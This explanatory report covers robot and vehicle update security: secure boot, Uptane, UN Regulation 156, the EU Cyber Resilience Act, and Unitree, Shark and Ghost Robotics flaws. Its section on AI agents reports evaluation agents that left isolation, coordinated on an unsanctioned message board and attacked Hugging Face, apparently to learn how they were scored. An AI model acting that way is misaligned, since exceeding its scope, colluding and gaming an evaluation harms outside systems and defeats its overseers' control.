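6. It restarts under secure boot, which checks the signature again at every start. Without secure boot, the robot would run software that someone had written straight to its storage, bypassing the earlier checks.
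7. Release 8 confirms that it is healthy, for example by reaching all the sensors and motor controllers. If no confirmation comes in time, the robot restarts from release 7. Without this step, a genuine but faulty release could leave the robot unusable.
8. The robot keeps a recovery path that works even if both slots fail. Without one, the owner may have to replace the computer. The path needs its own signature check, or an intruder could use it to avoid all the others.

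The standard for Uptane, a framework for vehicle updates, puts its checks in much the same order. It also recommends installing updates only when it is safe, such as when the vehicle is parked. Some control units have too little storage for a spare slot, so the standard recommends saving a copy of their working image elsewhere, such as on a larger computer in the vehicle, before overwriting it.

Steps 4 and 7 can conflict. If the robot refused every release below 8 as soon as it installed release 8, it could not go back to release 7 after a failed health check. It should therefore raise the minimum only after release 8 has passed that check.

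Secure boot is a chain of checks in which each program verifies the next one's signature before starting it. The first program is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, and the manufacturer's public key, or a fingerprint of it, is similarly protected. The first program checks the second, which checks the operating system, and so on. These checks don't find mistakes in signed software, and they accept an old signed release unless they also check the release number.

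### Why a checksum does not prove origin

A checksum is a short value that a device calculates from a file to detect damage. For example, a firmware file made of the numbers 12, 40 and 7 could use their sum, 59, as its checksum. If electrical noise turns the 40 into 41, the sum becomes 60 and the device rejects the file. But someone who changes the 40 to 90 can also change the checksum to 109, and the device will accept the altered file.

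Real checksums are more complicated, but anyone can calculate them. Anyone can also calculate a cryptographic hash, a file fingerprint designed so that finding two files with the same one is impractical. An intruder can't make a false image match the old hash, but can calculate a new hash and send it with the false image. The truck logger that researchers took over by radio had this weakness because it checked files only for damage.

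A valid signature requires the manufacturer's private key, which the intruder doesn't have. The manufacturer signs the image's hash, and the device checks that signature against a hash it calculates from the file it received. Any change to the image produces a different hash, which the intruder can't sign.

### Machines that accepted unapproved software

In a 2017 security study, Davide Quarta and colleagues examined an industrial robot controller whose firmware images were unsigned. Surve and colleagues credit early work on such controllers with showing that altered firmware and settings can compromise a robot's basic safety properties.

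Eight years later, the Unitree Go2 had a similar gap. Its USB recovery mode was open, and it had no secure boot. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* lists this gap as the last of ten flaws, some of which concern the robot's Bluetooth setup. Fixing the other nine would not remove altered firmware, because it runs beneath the robot's Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and account protections.

The researchers used the recovery mode to copy the Go2's firmware, which contained stored credentials, cryptographic keys and control programs. They say the storage could also be rewritten, but they report no test in which altered firmware moved the robot. The study is therefore stronger evidence that someone could replace the software than that they could use it to control the legs.

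The Autel MaxiCharger AC Elite Home, a home car charger, did not properly validate update images, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Autel MaxiCharger AC Elite Home Software Update Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature* (2026). Someone standing at the charger could use this flaw to run their own code without logging in. Researchers at Fuzzware.io, the company behind the four-vendor worm, found the flaw. Autel learned of it in March 2026 and fixed it in firmware version 1.40.81, and the advisory followed in July.

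The Autel case shows that buyers can't tell from a product description's promise of signed updates whether the device checks the signatures properly.

### Old software with a valid signature

Digital Watch's *Researchers gain control of tesla charger Through firmware downgrade* explains that Tesla cars can update the firmware of Tesla's Wall Connector charger through the charging cable. Researchers from the French security company Synacktiv imitated a car and used this route to install an older release with known weaknesses. Because that release was Tesla's own software, a signature check alone could not have stopped them.

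Zero Day Initiative attributes the flaw to the lack of protection against downgrades. It notes that an attacker had to be physically present and exploit other flaws as well. Tesla fixed the problem in version 24.44.3 by giving every firmware image a number. The charger stores the number of its current release and refuses any image with a lower one. Synacktiv's *Exploiting the Tesla Wall Connector from its charge port connector* later reported a way to bypass this check.

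Refusing old releases also makes it harder for manufacturers to go back when a new release is less reliable than the last, as sometimes happens. Under Uptane's guidance, a carmaker that wants to return to older software has to approve it again under a higher release number, using keys it keeps offline. The carmaker could avoid this step by never raising the number, but the guidance advises against that because it would make rollback possible again.

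### Two approvals for every update

With ordinary signed updates, anyone who steals a manufacturer's signing key may be able to approve software for every machine the manufacturer has sold. Uptane reduces this risk by dividing the authority to approve updates. *zk-ScalHard* (2026), a paper proposing a successor, calls Uptane the current industry standard for updating vehicles over the air.

Uptane uses two separate servers. The first, the image repository, holds approved software images and signed information about them. People control it and change it fairly rarely, so they can keep its most important keys offline. The second, the director, selects the images each vehicle should install. A vehicle sends the director a signed list of its installed software, and the director looks the vehicle up in a database and replies with signed instructions.

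The director responds to cars automatically, so at least some of its keys have to stay online, where they are easier to steal. The primary, a computer in the car, compares the director's instructions with the image repository's records and accepts an image only if both give the same length and hash. The image repository's records should also include the compatible hardware and a release number.

Each server has four signing roles. Uptane's guidance gives examples of how many keys each might need on the image repository:

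| Role | What it signs | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The size and hash of each image | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | A record of which lists belong together | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | A notice of the newest snapshot | 1 of 2 |

All these records have expiry dates. Without them, an intruder between the car and the servers could keep sending last month's genuine records, and the car would never learn that a fix existed. Uptane calls this a freeze attack. The guidance suggests that root records might last a year and that records that change more often should expire sooner. The car also needs a trustworthy clock, because it can't recognize an expired record if an intruder can set the time back.

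### What a thief can do with one key

If a thief steals one of a carmaker's four targets keys and uses it to sign false brake software, the signature is mathematically valid, but the car rejects the record because it has only one of the three required signatures. The carmaker can then use its root keys to publish a new list of keys without the stolen one.

Other keys are more useful to a thief on their own. One timestamp key is enough to sign a notice, so a thief who had one and also controlled a car's connection might keep telling the car that nothing new was available. This would delay a fix but would not get false software into the car.

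A supplier's key is more dangerous. Carmakers can let a brake supplier sign images for its own parts, and the guidance allows them to require a signature from only one of two keys. An attacker who stole one key could then sign a false image for those parts, although the director would still have to assign it to a car. The guidance recommends requiring more signatures where a supplier's keys cover more control units. It also tells carmakers to confirm each delivery by a second route, such as a video call in which the supplier reads out the hashes.

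Someone who stole the director's online keys could choose among approved images and might order a combination that doesn't work together. They could not add false software to the image repository, and cars would refuse images with lower release numbers. But some small control units check only the director's instructions and rely on the primary for the other checks. An intruder who controlled both the director and the primary could get past such a unit's check.

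### What Uptane leaves unsolved

According to the guidance, attackers who steal enough of the image repository's keys can tamper with images undetected. They don't need any keys if they can alter the software before the carmaker signs it. Uptane's standard doesn't cover malicious code inside a trusted package or attacks on the systems that build the software.

It also excludes problems with programming control units through diagnostic services. A car could handle every over-the-air update correctly and still accept false firmware from a workshop tester if all its control units unlocked with the same secret calculation. Carmakers have to protect both routes because an intruder can use whichever is weaker.

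Uptane's design has had flaws. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) reviews several attempts to analyze it mathematically. In 2024, Lorch and colleagues rediscovered all five known vulnerabilities and found six new ones, which Uptane's standards body acknowledged. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues tested an implementation. Its defenses worked against the attacks they modeled, but some attacks, such as freezing, became possible when the implementation left out protections such as expiry checks.

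Hagen and colleagues, one of whom works at Volvo, used a program called ProVerif to check a model of UniSUF, a newer update framework, against an attacker who controls all communication. In the model, the attacker could not alter a software image or return a vehicle to an earlier version. The researchers argued separately, without ProVerif, that an update always finishes. Results like these can rule out whole classes of design errors, but a programmer can still make a mistake when turning the design into code.

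The number of signatures to check adds to the carmaker's costs, though it doesn't make the updates less secure. *zk-ScalHard* notes that the director has to check 100 signatures every time a car with 100 control units reports its software. If a million such cars reported once a day, the director would have to check 100 million signatures a day, or about 1,160 a second.

### When the intruder controls the updater

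A machine normally relies on its existing software to download, check and install an update sent over the network. An intruder who controls that software can make it skip the update or falsely report that the update was installed. In the four-vendor worm demonstration, the researchers' software on the Tesla charger blocked later updates in this way. Publishing a fix may therefore not repair machines that have already been taken over, though it still protects the others.

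Network recovery is the quickest and cheapest option when some trustworthy part of the machine still works, such as a separate security chip or start-up code that the intruder can't change. Without such hardware, according to Uptane's guidance, it is difficult to make sure that a remote update reaches a compromised control unit securely. If the intruder has the unit's own key, the carmaker can't be sure which device it is communicating with.

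A cable lets a technician bypass the infected software, provided that the recovery program runs from protected memory and checks signatures. But someone has to reach every machine, which also slowed Fiat Chrysler's recall after the Jeep demonstration. Uptane's guidance still recommends manual updates after a serious key theft, partly so that mechanics can inspect the vehicles. Some small control units can't replace the director's keys over the air, so they need a manual update anyway.

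The Go2's open USB mode would let an owner write clean software back to the robot, if they could get a trustworthy copy. But a manufacturer can give owners the same way to recover while refusing unsigned images, so this benefit doesn't justify leaving the mode open.

Replacing hardware is the last resort, used when the owner can no longer trust a machine's start-up code or keys. It costs the most and can look like an attack, because the new control unit has a key that the director has no record of. Uptane's guidance suggests that authorized mechanics report the change by phone, email or a private website. It doesn't settle how to handle spare parts from other companies, although it says older vehicles depend heavily on them.

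### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates in vehicles, and Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity. Regulation 156 entered into force on January 22, 2021 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021). Manufacturers need a certified system for managing updates and approval for each new type of vehicle.

Engineering firm Intecs Solutions (2021) summarizes the regulation's main technical duties. Manufacturers must protect the delivery of updates and ensure that they are authentic and intact. For over-the-air updates, the vehicle must have enough power before the update starts and be able to restore its functions if it fails. Manufacturers must also tell users what an update is for, what it changes, how long it should take and whether it succeeded. If updating while driving might be unsafe, they must prevent anyone from driving the vehicle until the update finishes.

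The regulation also covers updates that workshops install by cable, according to the consultancy itemis, although some duties apply only to over-the-air updates. This closes part of the gap that Uptane leaves around diagnostic programming. Manufacturers must achieve the results the regulation sets, but they don't have to use Uptane or any particular arrangement of keys.

Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* lists cars, goods vehicles, trailers, farm vehicles and towed farm equipment as within the regulation's scope if they permit software updates. For cars, goods vehicles and trailers built in unlimited numbers, the agency gives these EU dates:

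| Date | What the regulation applies to |
|---|---|
| July 6, 2022 | New vehicle types whose makers change approved features by update after registration |
| July 7, 2024 | All new vehicle types |
| July 7, 2026 | New complete vehicles whose makers change approved features by update after registration |
| July 7, 2029 | New vehicles that another company finishes, such as a van with a custom body |

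The regulation also uses identification numbers for approved software, which an inspector can read from the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) summarizes amendments to the provisions on these numbers, which the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted in November 2025. The numbers help an inspector find outdated software, but they are less useful against an intruder who controls the unit that reports them.

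### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Regulation 156 doesn't cover robots and chargers, because they are not road vehicles. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network. It exempts cars, trucks and trailers that fall under the EU's vehicle safety rules. A delivery robot would therefore come under the act, even though the van that carries it would come under Regulation 156.

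The act entered into force on December 10, 2024, but most of its duties apply from December 11, 2027. From then on, manufacturers must protect new products against unauthorized changes to their software and distribute updates securely. They must normally provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default, and users must be able to turn them off.

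Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and give a first warning within 24 hours of learning of them. This duty includes products sold before the act's main date. The update duties generally don't cover those earlier products, so a robot sold in 2026 may never have to meet them unless someone substantially modifies it after December 2027.

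Suppliers have begun to sell products with the act in mind. Canonical's Ubuntu Core 26, an operating system for connected devices, accepts only signed components and comes with up to 15 years of security maintenance, according to Help Net Security's *Canonical ships Ubuntu Core 26 with 15 years of security maintenance*. That is three times the act's usual minimum. But a robot maker using it would still have to test each fix, send it to its machines, and write its own fixes for the motor-control software.

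## Robot setup links and takeover from robot to robot

Someone has to connect a new robot to the internet before it can download a security update, usually from a phone it has never communicated with. Researchers have repeatedly found robots whose setup connections accepted far more than a Wi-Fi password, from anyone nearby. In August 2026, one researcher reported that a humanoid robot could use its setup connection to take over another.

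### From the box to the fleet

Suppose a warehouse employee unpacks a new robot and opens the manufacturer's app, which finds the robot over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. The app sends the robot the name and password of the warehouse's Wi-Fi, and the robot joins the network.

The robot then contacts the manufacturer's cloud service, servers that relay commands and data over the internet. The service links the robot's serial number to the employee's account. The employee can then look through the robot's camera or tell the robot where to go, even from another city. A business with many robots may also enroll each one in a fleet service that assigns jobs, collects fault reports and installs updates.

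Linking a robot to an account establishes who owns it, and this step is easy to get wrong. A serial number is weak evidence of ownership because manufacturers often print it on the case. A code hidden inside the packaging is better evidence, as is requiring someone to hold down a button on the robot during setup. If the warehouse sells the robot, the service has to unlink the warehouse's account, or the warehouse could still drive the robot.

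Many robots run Linux, an operating system that normally lets only an administrator change the network settings. The administrator account, called root, can also read or change almost everything else on the computer. A careful developer would split the setup work between two programs. One with few privileges would receive the Bluetooth messages, check the values in them and pass those values to the other, which could change only the Wi-Fi settings. Running the whole setup program as root is easier, but then a mistake in the code that reads a Wi-Fi name can give an intruder control of the entire computer.

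Owners replace their routers and move their robots, so manufacturers have a reason to keep the setup connection available long after first use. A flaw in that connection can then remain for the life of the robot.

### One set of keys for four models

On September 20, 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw they called UniPwn in the Bluetooth setup of four Unitree robots. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

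The robots encrypted their setup messages, but they all used the same keys, which Makris had published in July. Anyone with those keys could pass as an authorized user. The shared dock key had the same weakness, but here an outsider could get the keys without dismantling a robot.

The robots also passed the Wi-Fi name and password, unchecked, to a program running as root, which could treat part of that text as a command. Giving each robot its own key should have prevented a stranger from submitting the text at all. Checking the text properly might alone still have let a stranger change the robots' Wi-Fi settings, but it should have prevented them from taking control of the robots' computers.

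According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the public record of the input flaw, all Unitree models use firmware that comes from the same original code. One mistake could therefore affect both humanoids and four-legged robots.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. They told IEEE Spectrum that they made little progress and that the company stopped replying in July. Makris had previously found a hidden way into an older Unitree robot, the Go1, and described bad experiences communicating with the company. On September 29, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users "in the near future", but it didn't say which flaws were still open.

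Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, suggested that until then owners keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. He added that an owner would have to hack the robot to secure it properly. Makris was worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing, and said the force had ignored attempts to warn it.

Ecovacs, another Chinese manufacturer, made the same mistake as Unitree. GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key* records that Ecovacs robots shared one fixed Bluetooth key, so someone within radio range could control any robot that used it. A US government advisory reproduced by GCVE warned that attackers could in some cases take complete control of Ecovacs robots.

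### A protected key that the cloud gave to strangers

Olivier Laflamme, another security researcher, spent about three months studying the G1 EDU and published the results on August 27, 2026, under the name UniBLEed. Unitree lists the G1 EDU separately from the standard G1, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree robots have the same flaws.

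This setup process had better protection than the one in UniPwn. To change the Wi-Fi settings, a phone needed a key for that particular robot. The robot sent the key only in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it, so a stranger who received the encrypted key should not have been able to use it.

Three safeguards failed anyway. The robot accepted the first setup message from any nearby device without Bluetooth pairing, the step in which two devices agree to trust each other. The cloud service then decrypted the key for anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether the account owned the robot. The Wi-Fi setup program didn't limit incoming text to the fixed space reserved for it in memory, so text that was too long could overwrite neighboring data that determined what the program did next. Laflamme used this error to gain root access to the computer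 that handles the robot's walking.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes the attack as needing no pairing or credentials. This is slightly too strong for the route Laflamme demonstrated, which used an account, although anyone could open one for free. Laflamme also reported a flaw in the G1's chatbot service that could give root access to someone already on the robot's network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates the severity of that flaw at 8.7 out of 10.

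Unitree handled this report much better. Paganini writes in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) that the company added the missing ownership check within about two months of the report and paid Laflamme $5,000 in bounties for reporting flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) puts the total at $6,700. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

Unitree added the ownership check on its own servers, so it took effect for every robot at once. After that, the route worked only for someone who had an account linked to the target robot or already had its key. The flaws in the robot itself needed new firmware, and on August 28 The Hacker News could not confirm that any release fixed them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme has since said that version 1.5.5.0, released on September 1, reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked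 it.

| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | G1 EDU |
| Failed check on the sender | All robots shared the same keys | The cloud gave a robot's key to people who didn't own it |
| Failed check on the input | The robot could run setup text as a command | Long setup text could overwrite memory |
| Published demonstration | Restarting a robot | Root access, and spread between two robots |
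| Manufacturer's response | Stopped replying, then promised updates | Fixed the cloud service before publication |

Neither fix shows whether Unitree's software is trustworthy in general. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that in February 2026 an outsider could alter the company's firmware updates and its robots would still accept them as genuine.

### What a test with two robots can show

Makris and Finisterre said that UniPwn was "wormable" because an infected robot could find and infect others by Bluetooth. The design made this a reasonable conclusion, since the robots had Bluetooth radios and shared the same keys. But the demonstration they published only restarted a robot. GCVE's record rates the flaw as not automatable, but that rating is a judgment, not an experimental result, so it doesn't prove the researchers wrong.

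Laflamme tested spread between two G1 robots in one room. The test is the most direct public evidence that one robot can take over another through a setup link. It doesn't show how far an infection would spread through a building or how often it would fail.

A rough calculation shows what is missing. The number of robots that each infected robot goes on to infect is about:

robots within range × share that are vulnerable × chance that an attempt works

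In a hypothetical warehouse, each robot comes within range of ten others, 80% of the robots are vulnerable and half of all attempts work. Each infected robot would infect four more on average (10 × 0.8 × 0.5), and the outbreak would grow. If updates cut the vulnerable share to 10%, that average would fall to 0.5 and the outbreak would probably die out. Updating most of a fleet can therefore protect even the robots that miss the update. Laflamme's test had only two robots, so the first could infect at most one other, and the test could not measure how an outbreak spreads through a fleet.

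UniBLEed also relied on Unitree's cloud service for each robot's key. Unitree could therefore interrupt the spread by changing that service, and Laflamme says the ownership check breaks the attack sequence used in the test. Unitree could not interrupt UniPwn this way, because an attacker with the shared keys needed nothing from the company. UniPwn was more worrying in this respect, even though its researchers demonstrated less.

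The physical consequences are also partly untested. Laflamme warned that an intruder could tamper with the G1's movement software and turn off its collision detection, which matters because the robot weighs about 90 pounds. Root access to the computer that controls walking makes this plausible, but the published accounts describe no test in which an infected robot made another robot walk into something.

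### One vacuum's certificate, many vacuums

A robot connected to the cloud doesn't have to be near another robot to reach it. In July 2026, a researcher known as tokay0 published a flaw in Shark robot vacuums. Their manufacturer, SharkNinja, runs the vacuums' cloud service on Amazon Web Services (AWS).

Each vacuum used a certificate to identify itself to the cloud. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, SharkNinja had not limited that certificate to the vacuum's own messages. Someone who extracted it could run commands as root on other vacuums in the same AWS region (a geographic group of Amazon data centers).

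tokay0 tested this only on vacuums bought for the purpose. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the credentials from one model worked on a second model, where the researcher controlled the vacuum's movement. The stored Wi-Fi password and home map were also within reach, as was the live camera on models that had one. This fits the definition of takeover, though a vacuum can do much less damage than a humanoid. The attacker needed only the first vacuum's certificate, not the vacuum itself, so the case shows one robot's identity commanding another rather than an infection passing between them.

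*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth, a tester at the security company Finite State, who called the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The cloud verified that a certificate was genuine but gave its holder far too much permission.

Over 24 hours, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those vacuums (44%) responded to a harmless-looking check for the command feature. CyberInsider reasonably describes these as apparently vulnerable, but tokay0 did not break into them. An older firmware version on another Shark vacuum had stricter permissions, so the mistake may date from a later change to how SharkNinja registered its products.

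tokay0 reported the flaw on March 1, and SharkNinja acknowledged it on March 12. The company promised a completion date by July 10 but missed it, according to the researcher, who published three days later. SharkNinja fixed the problem on July 20, so the repair took about 20 weeks from the first report and only one from publication. Because the company could correct the permissions in its cloud account, owners didn't have to install anything. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

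Other manufacturers have made similar mistakes. IAPP reports that in February 2026, an owner of a DJI Romo vacuum found that the cloud accepted that device's credentials for about 7,000 others in more than 20 countries. In October, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) relayed an investigation by The Verge into what appeared to be the company's whole active fleet. A researcher could access 13 million conversations between the robots and their users. Much of the harm in these two cases was potential data theft, but as with the Shark flaw, the cause was that the service didn't properly limit each user or device to its own robots.

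### The operator who could not regain control

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use outdoors. The Spanish agency INCIBE has coordinated two sets of findings about the robot's manufacturer, Ghost Robotics.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reports several flaws in version 0.27.2 of the robot. The most serious, rated 9.2 out of 10, was that the link between the robot and its control tablet had no encryption or authentication, so an outsider could imitate the tablet and take full control. The robot's physical ports didn't authenticate devices either, and the app contained login credentials that gave access to the robot.

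INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes the second set of vulnerabilities, which affected version 5.5.0 of the app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could reach its administration page without logging in. From there, they could watch the cameras, move the robot and operate its emergency stop. Someone with a modified app could also join a session without the real operator noticing.

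The third of the newer flaws is perhaps the worst for safety. Because the robot and app didn't verify that messages were authentic and unaltered, an attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. An operator who notices a takeover normally expects to be able to stop the robot, but the stop command may never arrive if it uses the network the intruder controls.

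INCIBE reported no fix in either advisory and recorded no exploitation of the flaws. The advisories cover different versions, and the second doesn't make clear whether Ghost Robotics had fixed the earlier flaws. All the attacks in the 2026 advisory require access to the robot's local network. A robot with that access could presumably send the same messages as a laptop, but neither advisory describes a test of one Vision 60 taking over another.

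### A thousand records and what they count

These cases involve wireless connections much more often than cables, and a larger collection of flaws shows a similar pattern. On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. In its first analysis, which used data up to November 16, the group assessed 1,134 records. Of these, 897 (79.1%) described flaws that an attacker could reach over a network or from nearby, and only 8 described ones that required physical contact with the hardware.

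The remaining 229 presumably required an attacker who could already use the machine or run software on it, which is a separate category on severity scales.

It would be wrong to read this as 79% of robot flaws. The group counted only 255 records as specific to robots, so at least three quarters of the 1,134 concern something else. Its figures for robots alone are more useful here:

| Finding | Robot records | Share of 255 |
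|---|---|---|
| An attacker could use the flaw over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| The group found confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| The flaw could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgment | 81 | 31.8% |

The group confirmed fixes for 90% of the AI software records. The lower figure for robots doesn't mean that half of all robot flaws remain open, because fixes can be hard to confirm. UniBLEed's discoverer, for example, has not tested the firmware that reportedly fixes it. Still, the size of the gap suggests that robot manufacturers are slower to repair flaws, or at least to document their repairs.

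The database is good evidence that missing logins are widespread, but it records flaws rather than attacks, so it is poor evidence of how often attackers take over robots. The number of records also doesn't measure how many devices are affected, since one record may concern a laboratory product with a few dozen users and another a device in a million homes. The Shark flaw had no number in the main public catalogue when tokay0 published it, although hundreds of thousands of vacuums appeared vulnerable, while the 2026 findings on the Vision 60's app had three catalogue numbers.

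The totals also depend on what researchers choose to study. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A more expensive robot with no recorded flaws may be secure, or nobody outside the company may have tested it. Flaws that require touching a machine may also be underreported if researchers find them less interesting, or if manufacturers treat anyone with physical access as authorized. Such flaws can be serious, as with the open USB recovery mode on the Go2.

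The number of records can rise without any increase in attacks. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures across all kinds of software doubled in 2026. If better tools find twice as many old mistakes, the count doubles even though the products are no weaker. Commercial interests may also affect which records are selected. VicOne, a security company, helped build the database, and CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, describes VicOne's researchers as the organizers of the group's robot-hacking event.

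Measuring how common attacks are would require reports of real incidents and the number of robots in use. The EU's duty to report actively exploited flaws should eventually provide some of this information, but it has applied only since September.

### When the attacker is an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan a task and carry it out with software tools. An agent can change how much skill an attacker needs and how many products they can examine. It still depends on the same missing checks as a human attacker, and it can't extend the range of a Bluetooth radio or produce a signature without the key.

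Alias Robotics built Cybersecurity AI (CAI), a security-testing agent. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) tried it on consumer robots, including an autonomous lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. One of the paper's contributors wrote in an account published by IOActive (2026) that CAI received only each robot's product name and access to it, with no documentation or earlier research, and concluded that the barrier of specialized knowledge "no longer exists".

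That conclusion goes a little too far. Experienced researchers chose the robots, arranged the access and knew how to judge the results, and the company that built the tool also ran the study. But the work undermines the idea that a robot is safe because few people understand its software. The DJI Romo case, which came from outside the security industry, supports this. The owner wanted to drive the vacuum with a video game controller and used an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, to work out how it communicated with the cloud and to help build the app. The owner accidentally discovered they had access to thousands of other people's vacuums.

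Defenders can use the same abilities. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 previously known bugs when researchers gave them the code without hints. The models also found a new flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design, and its developers have since patched it. A robot manufacturer could use such a model to search its setup program for errors before selling the robot. However, an attacker needs only one flaw that the manufacturer missed, and old robots may never receive the fixes.

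Alias Robotics has also run CAI on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. In *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), the agent gathered information and then prepared an attack on the manufacturer's cloud service. This shows that a robot can carry an AI agent capable of security work. But the researchers installed the agent and set its goal, and its target was a cloud service, not a second robot.

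The best evidence that agents might attack a target on their own initiative comes from software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored.

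The incident involved no robots, but it is relevant because the agents coordinated and attacked an outside system, Hugging Face, while pursuing a goal of their own. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that an agent will attack only what a person has told it to. It is unknown how likely an agent in a robot would be to do something similar. Many robots give their AI model a short list of actions, such as walking to a place or picking up an object, and no way to send arbitrary network messages. The agents in the evaluation had computers and cybersecurity tasks, which made an attack much easier.

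As of early December 2026, no public case shows an AI agent in one robot choosing to take over another. In Laflamme's test, a person designed the attack and selected both robots. Fortune (2026) describes an AI agent controlling a whole community's household devices, but only as a hypothetical.

Even if one robot took over another, it could be hard to show that an agent had chosen to do it. The second robot would receive the same messages whether an agent selected it, a person gave the order or a worm followed fixed instructions. Investigators would need the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, preferably with its written reasoning. An intruder with root access might be able to delete all of these.

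An agent that a company has legitimately installed in its robot may already be able to use the robot's certificate and network connection without having to steal anything. Before the July fix, that access would have been enough to command other vacuums on Shark's service.

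## Proving who sent a command

SharkNinja could stop one vacuum from commanding another by correcting permissions on its servers. That kind of fix does not stop a false command that reaches a motor through a charging cable, a diagnostic adapter or a Bluetooth setup program. If the motor's own control unit checks who sent each command, the connection the intruder used matters much less.

The usual way to prove who sent a command is to attach a message authentication code (MAC), a tag made with a secret key, which CAN frames normally lack. Most classic CAN networks that have any security use Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), a standard from the AUTOSAR partnership, according to *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (Krishnamoorthy and Nandha, 2026).

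### How a brake unit checks a command

Suppose a car's pedal unit sends commands to its brake unit, and the factory has given both the same secret key. For each command, the pedal unit computes a tag:

T = MAC(K, I ‖ D ‖ F)

- T is the tag.
- K is the secret key.
- I is the identifier, a number for this type of message.
- D is the data, such as the braking force.
- F is the freshness value, here a counter that goes up with every message.
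- ‖ means that the sender joins the items end to end.

The tag depends on both the message's identifier and its data, so changing either one changes the tag. An intruder therefore can't take the tag from a harmless message and attach it to a brake command. The algorithm is public, unlike the calculations in older workshop testers, and only the key has to stay secret.

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) sets the order of the steps:

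1. The sender computes the tag from the current counter.
2. It adds the tag, and usually part of the counter, to the data.
3. It raises the counter by one.
4. The receiver works out the full counter value that the sender should have used.
5. It computes its own tag from the key, the identifier, the received data and that counter.
6. It acts on the command if the two tags match, and otherwise discards it.

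The sender can save space by transmitting only the last bits of the counter. The last eight bits are the remainder after dividing the counter by 256. If the counter is at 1,000, the pedal unit sends 232. The brake unit last accepted 999, so it uses the next number with that remainder, 1,000, and the tags match.

If an intruder records this frame and resends it after the brake unit has reached 1,005, the brake unit uses 1,256, the next number with a remainder of 232. The tag it computes for 1,256 doesn't match the one made for 1,000, so it rejects the command, even though the pedal unit originally sent it.

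Krishnamoorthy and Nandha tested a design of this kind, with 16 counter bits, on a laboratory network. A separate device recorded ten commands that asked for 75% engine torque during simulated highway driving, then replayed them during simulated city braking. The receiver acted on all ten when it had no protection, but with the protection it rejected them all and still accepted all 32,978 genuine commands. The sender and receiver were on one chip, and the researchers tried altered frames only in simulation, so the test is strong evidence that the design stops simple replays and weaker evidence that it stops other attacks.

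A counter proves that a command is newer than the last accepted one, but not that it is recent. An intruder can block a command and send it later, and the receiver may still accept it if nothing newer has arrived. The two researchers say that systems with deadlines need a separate timing check.

### Fitting the tag into eight bytes

The MAC algorithm in SecOC's standard profiles produces 128 bits, twice what the data field of a classic CAN frame can hold. SecOC Profile 1 therefore sends only the first 24 bits of the tag and the last 8 bits of the freshness value:

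24 + 8 = 32 bits = 4 bytes

That leaves four of the eight bytes for the command. Both units still use the full counter in the calculation and shorten only what they send.

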